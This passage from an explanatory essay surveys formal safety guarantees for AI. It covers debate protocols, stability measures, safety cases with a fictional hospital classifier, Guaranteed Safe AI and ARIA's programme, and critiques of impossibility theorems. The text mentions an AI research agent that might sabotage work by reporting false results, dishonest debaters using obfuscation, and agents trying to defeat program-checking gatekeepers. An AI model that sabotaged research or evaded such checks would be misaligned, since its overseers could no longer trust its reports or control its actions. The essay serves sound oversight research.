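The authors add that people should be suspicious of any argument that depends on the exact combination of many imprecise judgements. A mathematical proof, however, is only valid if every step is right, and they suggest that future protocols could require machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims.

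But many safety questions resemble the last row of the table. A program is free of backdoors only if every function is, so splitting that claim among 10,000 functions gives ρ = 10,000. Testing each function more would make the evidence about it more stable, but wouldn't change ρ for the claim about the whole program. The prover would have to find a different way to split the claim, and there may not be one.

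The prover-estimator theorem limits the average reward of a dishonest prover even when an argument is unstable, but it guarantees that an honest prover can win only when the argument is stable. The protocol can therefore reject a true answer to an unstable question, whereas underestimating K in doubly-efficient debate can cause the judge to accept a false one. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* includes stability among its assumptions.

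The safe half also has conditions. It compares a fixed prover with an estimator that has adapted to that prover, and its guarantee holds on average over questions. The bound on the estimator's computation contains a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims. For 99 subclaims this factor is about 10⁸⁹, so the theorem is practical only when a claim is split into a few subclaims at a time.

### Checking stability during the debate

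*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes most of these limitations by having the second debater check the condition. The method relies on the smallest valid ρ being equal to the combining rule's *fractional block sensitivity*, a quantity from complexity theory that a linear program can calculate.

In each round, Alice splits the claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. Bob calculates ρ, and Alice loses at once if ρ exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim for the next round, using probabilities from the same calculation. At the end, a person judges the remaining claim.

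If Alice states that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, Bob picks one of the 66 at random. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob picks a false subclaim with probability at least 17/66, which is 1/ρ. After d rounds, the chance of catching Alice is at least 1/ρᵈ, and repeating the debate raises that chance. Bob doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, so obfuscation doesn't help Alice.

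Honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for each question separately. Stability no longer has to be assumed, because Bob verifies it for every split. This works only if both sides have agreed on a combining rule simple enough to analyse, and someone still has to judge whether the rule is right. For example, Bob can calculate the sensitivity of a majority vote among papers, but he can't calculate whether a majority of papers is a good reason to believe the claim.

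Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask human judges questions and has no information about how they reach their answers. If every split has sensitivity at least ρ and the final questions are all different, a reliable check requires on the order of ρᵈ judgements.

Replacing the two debaters with a single AI system doesn't remove the need for stability. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate assumes two AI systems of equal ability, one of them truthful. In their alternative, a single AI system proves its answer to the judge. One version needs on the order of 1/ε human judgements and requires the answer to stay the same when any small share ε of the judgements is wrong. They argue that this condition is justified because people make mistakes anyway, so an answer that a few mistakes could overturn means little. They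 also cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such single-prover method works for every computation that depends on outside judgements.

### Experiments so far

No published experiment appears to have measured K or ρ on real judgements by people or models. Guan and Hou (2026) came closest in *When Debate Fails*. They trained a prover and an estimator to debate reading-comprehension questions about long passages. Both began as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, and larger models judged the final claims. The two systems fell into degenerate strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information.

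Guan and Hou conclude that training may not find an equilibrium that exists in theory. This concern is reasonable because the theorem assumes an estimator that has already adapted to the prover. But the experiment doesn't show whether stability held. They represented the condition by taking a majority vote over several checks of each final claim, which reduces noise in those judgements but doesn't show how sensitive the combining rules are. They also trained the estimator only to give accurate probabilities instead of using the protocol's rewards. The test was short, with the prover updated every five iterations for at most 100 iterations, or about 20 times, and the model was very small.

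### How to measure ρ and K

If the combining rule is explicit, the linear program gives ρ without an experiment. In a real debate, the rule may be a person's or a model's overall impression of the evidence. An experimenter could show the judge an argument with ten subclaims, mark some as true and the rest as false, and ask whether the conclusion follows. Ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations, so with a model as judge the experimenter could try them all and repeat each to average out noise. Suppose the judge accepts the conclusion when all ten are marked true. If changing any one of them overturns that verdict, ρ is 10 when all ten are true. If overturning it always takes at least three changes, ρ is at most 10/3. With many more subclaims, the experimenter can't try every combination, and the ones tried give only a lower bound on ρ.

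To estimate K, the experimenter needs a plan that asks for many judgements, along with enough ratings to estimate the probability of each answer. A computer can then run the plan 1,000 times with those probabilities and 1,000 times with each probability shifted by up to two percentage points. If the share of yes answers changes by 20 points, K is at least 10, give or take one for sampling error.

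The shifts must all push towards the same final answer, because random shifts would mostly cancel and make K look small. The first set of runs can indicate which way to push by showing how often the plan ends in yes after each possible answer. The test should also include the questions with the closest results, since K has to hold for every input.

Like sampling a network's gradients, such a test can refute a claimed value of K but can't prove it. A proof has to come from the structure of the plan. For example, if no single judgement can change the final probability by more than 0.00001, whatever the earlier answers were, then a plan with a million judgements has a K of at most about 10.

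## What a guarantee adds to a safety case

Deciding whether to use a neural network calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and other industries, including carmaking and healthcare, have since adopted them. A theorem about the network can supply one step of the argument, but it rarely settles the decision alone. The rest of the case has to show that the theorem's conditions hold and that its conclusion is relevant to the safety claim.

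Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to cover a system from its first design to its retirement. They object that published cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) mostly argue that tests on the finished system found no problem. Aircraft engineers also run tests, but they can point to design decisions that made a crash less likely. A condition enforced by design is the same kind of evidence as those decisions.

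They also criticize a published template that supports the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack with evidence but no argument connecting the two. Citing a theorem next to a broad claim leaves the same gap. Four steps bring it into view:

1. State the claim, including the system, its use and the inputs it will meet.
2. List every condition, including those that connect the theorem's conclusion to the claim.
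3. Give each condition its status and evidence.
4. Name what would defeat each condition.

The fourth step guards against what safety engineers call "paper safety", a case that only rubber-stamps a decision.

### A fictional text classifier

Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine. The hospital and all its figures are fictional. A table turns each word into a vector, its embedding. The distance between two messages of equal length is the square root of the sum of the squared distances between their embeddings, position by position. The classifier is 1-Lipschitz by design. The hospital keeps a list of example emergencies and computes a certificate for each.

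For "chest pain since this morning", the urgent score leads by 0.9, so the margin formula gives a radius of 0.9/√2, or about 0.64. If "ache" lies 0.5 from "pain", replacing "pain" with "ache" can't change the verdict. If the patient also writes "dawn" for "morning", and "dawn" lies 0.5 from "morning", the total distance is about 0.71. That is more than the radius, so the certificate no longer applies.

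The hospital wants to claim that the classifier marks emergencies as urgent however patients word them. It needs a good deal of evidence beyond the theorem to support that claim.

| Condition | Status | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier has a Lipschitz bound of 1 | Enforced by design | A proof that covers every layer | A layer outside the proof |
| Rounding can't use up the margin | Proved after training | An error limit, subtracted from the margin | A different number format |
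| The certified weights are the ones running | Measured at samples | A hash comparison at each start | Fine-tuning without new certificates |
| The patient's wording is within the radius of an example | Measured at samples | Distances for 400 reworded messages | A paraphrase |
| Messages within the radius mean the same | Measured at samples | Nurses' review of 1,000 pairs | Opposites with similar vectors |
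| The verdict on the example is right | Measured at samples | Doctors' labels | Wrong labels |

Paraphrases are the most obvious gap. "It feels as if someone is sitting on my chest" describes the same emergency in ten words instead of five, so the distance between the two is undefined. Adding a single word also makes the distance undefined, even if the meaning doesn't change.

Words with opposite meanings can also have embeddings that lie close together, because embeddings usually reflect which words appear in similar contexts. If "better" is 0.4 from "worse", the theorem guarantees that a message with a radius of 0.64 gets the same verdict with either word, even though a nurse would act on the difference.

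Wrong labels are as easy to certify as correct ones. If the training data mark jaw pain, a possible sign of a heart attack, as routine, and the model learns that label with a large margin, it takes a larger change to the input to alter the wrong answer.

Fine-tuning needs more care than the table suggests. If the hospital fine-tunes the network while keeping the formula that produces the constrained weights, the Lipschitz bound still holds, but the margins change, so the hospital must recompute every radius. If it edits the finished weights directly, the bound may no longer hold either.

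The theorem still covers many inputs at once, which testing can't do. With ten near-synonyms for each word, a 30-word message has about four million versions with exactly three words replaced. One run of the classifier gives a radius, and the guarantee covers every version within it.

### How doubts combine

Suppose the hospital is certain of the Lipschitz bound and 95% confident in each of the other five conditions. Each has a 5% chance of failing, so the chance that at least one fails is no more than the sum, 25%. The hospital can therefore be at least 75% confident that all five hold, however the failures are related. If the failures are independent, its confidence is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Its confidence can reach 95% only if the five conditions always fail together.

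These percentages measure support for the argument, not the chance that the classifier is safe, since the classifier may be safe even if a condition fails. To reach 95% for the whole argument without assuming that the conditions are independent, the hospital could aim for 99% on each condition.

More mathematics can reduce only mathematical doubt. Removing all doubt about rounding would raise the minimum from 75% to 80%. But if the hospital were only 60% confident that a patient's wording falls within the radius, no proof about another part of the argument could raise support for the whole argument above 60%.

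Separate arguments for the same claim combine more favourably. Suppose nurses also review the messages marked routine, and this second safeguard has a 25% chance of failing. If the two safeguards fail independently, the chance that both fail is only about 6%. But if the nurses learned from the same wrong labels, they will tend to miss the same emergencies.

### A sketch for a frontier system

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* applies this approach to a much harder case, an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through debate and then has to defend four claims.

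| Claim | Support offered | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to their best play | Evidence that neither is holding back strong strategies | Only assumed, since no reliable method exists yet |
| Near their best play, they make few mistakes | A debate theorem | Follows if arguments are stable and human judgements good enough, both only assumed |
| The error rate stays low in use | Continued training | Depends on the first two claims |
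| The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm | An offline datacentre that resets after each task | Argued from the design of the setting |

The sketch depends heavily on the last claim. It uses a known result that continued training can limit the total loss, but only if the training signal is right and no small group of decisions can do much damage before the next update. The result would not cover an agent that could cause a catastrophe with a single decision.

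Because the claims are set out separately, a reader can trace the effect of a mistake. The error that Chen, Li and Xun found in the 2025 debate theorem affected the support for the second claim and, through it, the third. It had no bearing on whether the debaters were holding back or whether the datacentre was secure. The sketch concludes that a strong alignment argument of this kind is not yet possible.

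By its own account, it was the first detailed sketch of a frontier safety case to use theory about training, instead of test results, as its central evidence. It also notes that Google DeepMind had committed to producing safety cases for future systems above certain capability thresholds, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to similar documents. These commitments don't imply a theorem, because a safety case doesn't have to contain one. The published sketches also don't rule out a theorem in some developer's own system card, the report on a model's tests and risks. A card that relied on a theorem would need the same entries as the hospital's table.

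### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want mathematics to carry much more of the argument. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

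The hospital's certificate relates inputs to outputs. It has no world model, so it doesn't cover what happens to patients. A guarantee that no patient waits dangerously long would need a model of how staff respond to messages and how illnesses develop.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. At the lowest level, the assumptions about the world are only implicit in the training data. The next level is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. Higher levels include causal models that experts have fully audited and models proved to follow from the laws of physics. The highest level needs no model because the specification holds in every possible world. They rank specifications in a similar way. Engineers already write limited specifications, such as a rule that a robot must not collide with anything. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful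 advice would be harder to write because it would depend on a great many facts about the people who receive the advice.

The case for this effort is that tests can't provide enough confidence. Dalrymple and colleagues note that evaluators examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also suggest that a million miles of trouble-free driving would show that a car probably fails less than once per million miles. That overstates the evidence, because a car that fails exactly that often on average still has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence takes about three million miles without a failure, and the result applies only while the roads stay similar.

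### Modelling the world or moving the problem

Critics object that a proof applies only to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers have verified software for a Mars lander, for example, but the proof covered bugs in the code, not whether the lander would land safely. The threats that matter most involve human bodies and minds, which nobody can model precisely. Even with perfect equations, predicting what will happen would require measurements of the starting conditions that nobody can take.

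In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one method among several, but argues that a world model doesn't solve the safety problem: "you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model matches reality and that the verification is sound, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort asking directly what could go wrong. Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a small language model has far more weights than current verifiers can handle.

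Defenders answer the first objection by saying that the model can be imprecise, as long as the true behaviour always falls within the range it predicts. Suppose a delivery robot needs between 8 and 12 metres to stop, depending on its load and the road surface. A proof that it always starts braking at least 12 metres from an obstacle doesn't require the exact stopping distance. A monitor can check for conditions outside the model, such as ice, and switch the robot to a safer mode. Defenders also concede that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because language is too open-ended to specify.

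This answer works best where a cautious limit is easy to find. One proposal would require proof that the products of DNA synthesis machines are safe for humans, which Hatfield-Dodds says would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A defender can propose a narrower test, such as refusing any sequence whose proteins might help a virus enter a human cell. That test would block some useful gene therapies and miss harms that don't depend on entering cells that way, such as some toxins. The claim would therefore have to be narrowed from "safe" to "unable to infect by this route".

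One of Dalrymple and colleagues' three replies is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy proved safe under the model is safe in practice with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1% and 1,000 steps, that is 37%, because small chances of error add up over many steps. This formula requires ε to limit the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. If ε limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, the guaranteed probability is 1 − nε, which is zero in this example.

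Their second reply is that an AI system able to carry out complicated harmful plans must be able to predict the world well, so models good enough for a safety proof must be possible. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a planner needs to find only one route that works, while a safety proof has to cover every route to harm.

The third reply, which addresses Hatfield-Dodds's objection, is that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and building a world model at least means writing them down. That is true, but shifting the checking from the system to a world model helps only if the model is easier to check. Engineers can check the equations of flight more easily than they can test an aircraft controller on every flight, but a model of the millions of people an assistant advises may be harder to check than the assistant.

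Good predictions alone would not show that a system is safe. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, explains that a model can learn which conditions accompany accidents without learning what would happen if those conditions changed. For instance, if drivers in its data slow down in fog, a model might correctly predict few serious crashes on foggy days, but that prediction would be unreliable for a car that doesn't slow down.

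### Safeguarded AI in 2026

Dalrymple also launched a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder, to put these ideas into practice. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the budget as £59 million. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a *gatekeeper* that checks its proposals.

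The plan has changed a good deal. In ARIA's 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said the agency had stopped choosing a team to develop specialized AI for the programme because general models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. Dalrymple added that the selection would more likely than not have ended with no winner. ARIA later cancelled a second round of projects on systems that combine software with machinery, but the first-round projects continue to their planned end. Dalrymple became technical adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

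In the revised *Safeguarded AI* plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The £18 million set aside for specialized AI has gone to open-source tools that help AI agents write and check proofs. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to try the method on production software and hardware. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

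Software suits this kind of proof best. A program is already a formal object, so the world model can be limited to the processor and what an attacker can do. Ammann cites an earlier American programme, HACMS, whose verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. ARIA attributes its change of direction to the speed of AI progress, not to a failure to model the physical world, so the change doesn't prove the critics right. But the first demonstrations will not test whether the physical world can be modelled adequately, which is the condition the critics doubt most.

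Ammann expects that as AI systems take over writing proofs, people will mainly need to trust the specifications and assumptions, which they will still have to audit. A regulator who receives a proof will also need good reason to believe that it is about the system in question.

### Impossibility theorems have conditions too

Pessimistic theorems should be treated the same way. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues from five sets of mathematical results that machine learning cannot produce AI that is both safe and highly capable. Several of these results depend on conditions that greatly weaken them.

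According to one theorem, verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete, so no efficient method works for every system unless P = NP. The proof turns a logical formula into a system that is safe only if the formula is true for every input. Yao defends this worst-case analysis by arguing that a capable AI system may seek out the rare situations in which it can do harm. That argument supports considering the worst input to a given system, but the theorem is about the worst system a verifier could be given. Developers can choose to build a system that is easier to check, as the designers of 1-Lipschitz networks do.

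The theorem also covers only error tolerances below 2⁻ᵐ, which is already less than one in a billion at m = 30 and shrinks as m grows. It therefore doesn't apply to a tolerance of one in a billion for larger systems, although Yao says society will demand an error rate of at most that and places it inside the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. About three billion random tests without a failure would support such a rate with 95% confidence, if the tests resemble real use. Such testing is expensive but possible, though it offers little protection against an attacker who picks the inputs.

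Another theorem states that safe networks have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume in the space of possible weights. Its proof treats the safety margin as a continuous function of the weights. But if a network's margin is strictly larger than required, continuity implies that all networks with sufficiently similar weights are safe too, and together they take up some volume. The proof gets around this only because it changes the weights enough to use up the surplus margin, while its argument requires arbitrarily small changes.

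A single neuron is enough for a counterexample. Suppose it computes max(0, wx + b) for inputs x between 0 and 1, and an output of 0 is unsafe. With w = 1 and b = 2, the nearest unsafe input is −2, which is 2 away from the input range. Changing w and b by up to 0.1 each still leaves every unsafe input at least 1.7 away. If safety requires a distance of 1, every setting in that square of weights is safe, so the safe set does not have measure zero. Yao's own experiment also suggests this, since 0.372% of 50,000 random policies (about 186) met its safety threshold, and random sampling would almost never hit a set of measure zero.

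Two further results assume much of what they conclude. The theorem that training almost never reaches a safe system assumes that the safe set is extremely thin. The set must be thinner than measure zero alone requires, because a path can cross a flat sheet even though the sheet has no volume. The theorem that safe behaviour is astronomically rare assumes that exactly one function is safe. If instead a system were unsafe only when it answered yes to one particular question, half of all yes-or-no functions would be safe.

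The conditions are much easier to find in a later paper, *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026), which considers an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that must decide from the code whether each may run. No set of machine-checkable rules can approve every program that never performs a forbidden action without also approving at least one that does.

The proof uses programs that search for a solution to a puzzle and perform the forbidden action only if they find one. Such a program is safe exactly when its search never succeeds, and no general method can confirm that for every puzzle. For example, one program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Certifying this program as safe would mean proving Goldbach's conjecture, which is still an open problem.

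Pérez-Acle gives three conditions that a real system must meet for the theorem to apply. Its programs must be able to express any computation and run without a time limit, the rule must concern what a program visibly does rather than its text, and every verdict must come with evidence that a machine can check. A time limit, for example, makes every case decidable, but a checker that is always right must then spend nearly the whole limit on some programs, so it may do no better than running them in a sandbox.

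Among random programs, few unsafe ones were hard to detect. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million programs at random, and about 1.6% were unsafe. Checking the first 32 steps of each run missed about 0.2% of the unsafe ones among the longest programs, and checking 128 steps missed none. But seven of eight checkers made mistakes on programs written to defeat them. Each of these programs computed the checker's verdict on its own code and then did the opposite. The only checker that was always right simulated the program for the full time limit.

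A gatekeeper can avoid having to judge every program, however, by admitting only those that arrive with a valid proof. The Linux kernel does something similar with small extension programs, rejecting any that its verifier can't prove safe. This approach also rejects some safe programs. An AI agent that tried to defeat such a gatekeeper could cause needless refusals, but it could get an unsafe program through only if the rules, the checker or the model of the machine were wrong.
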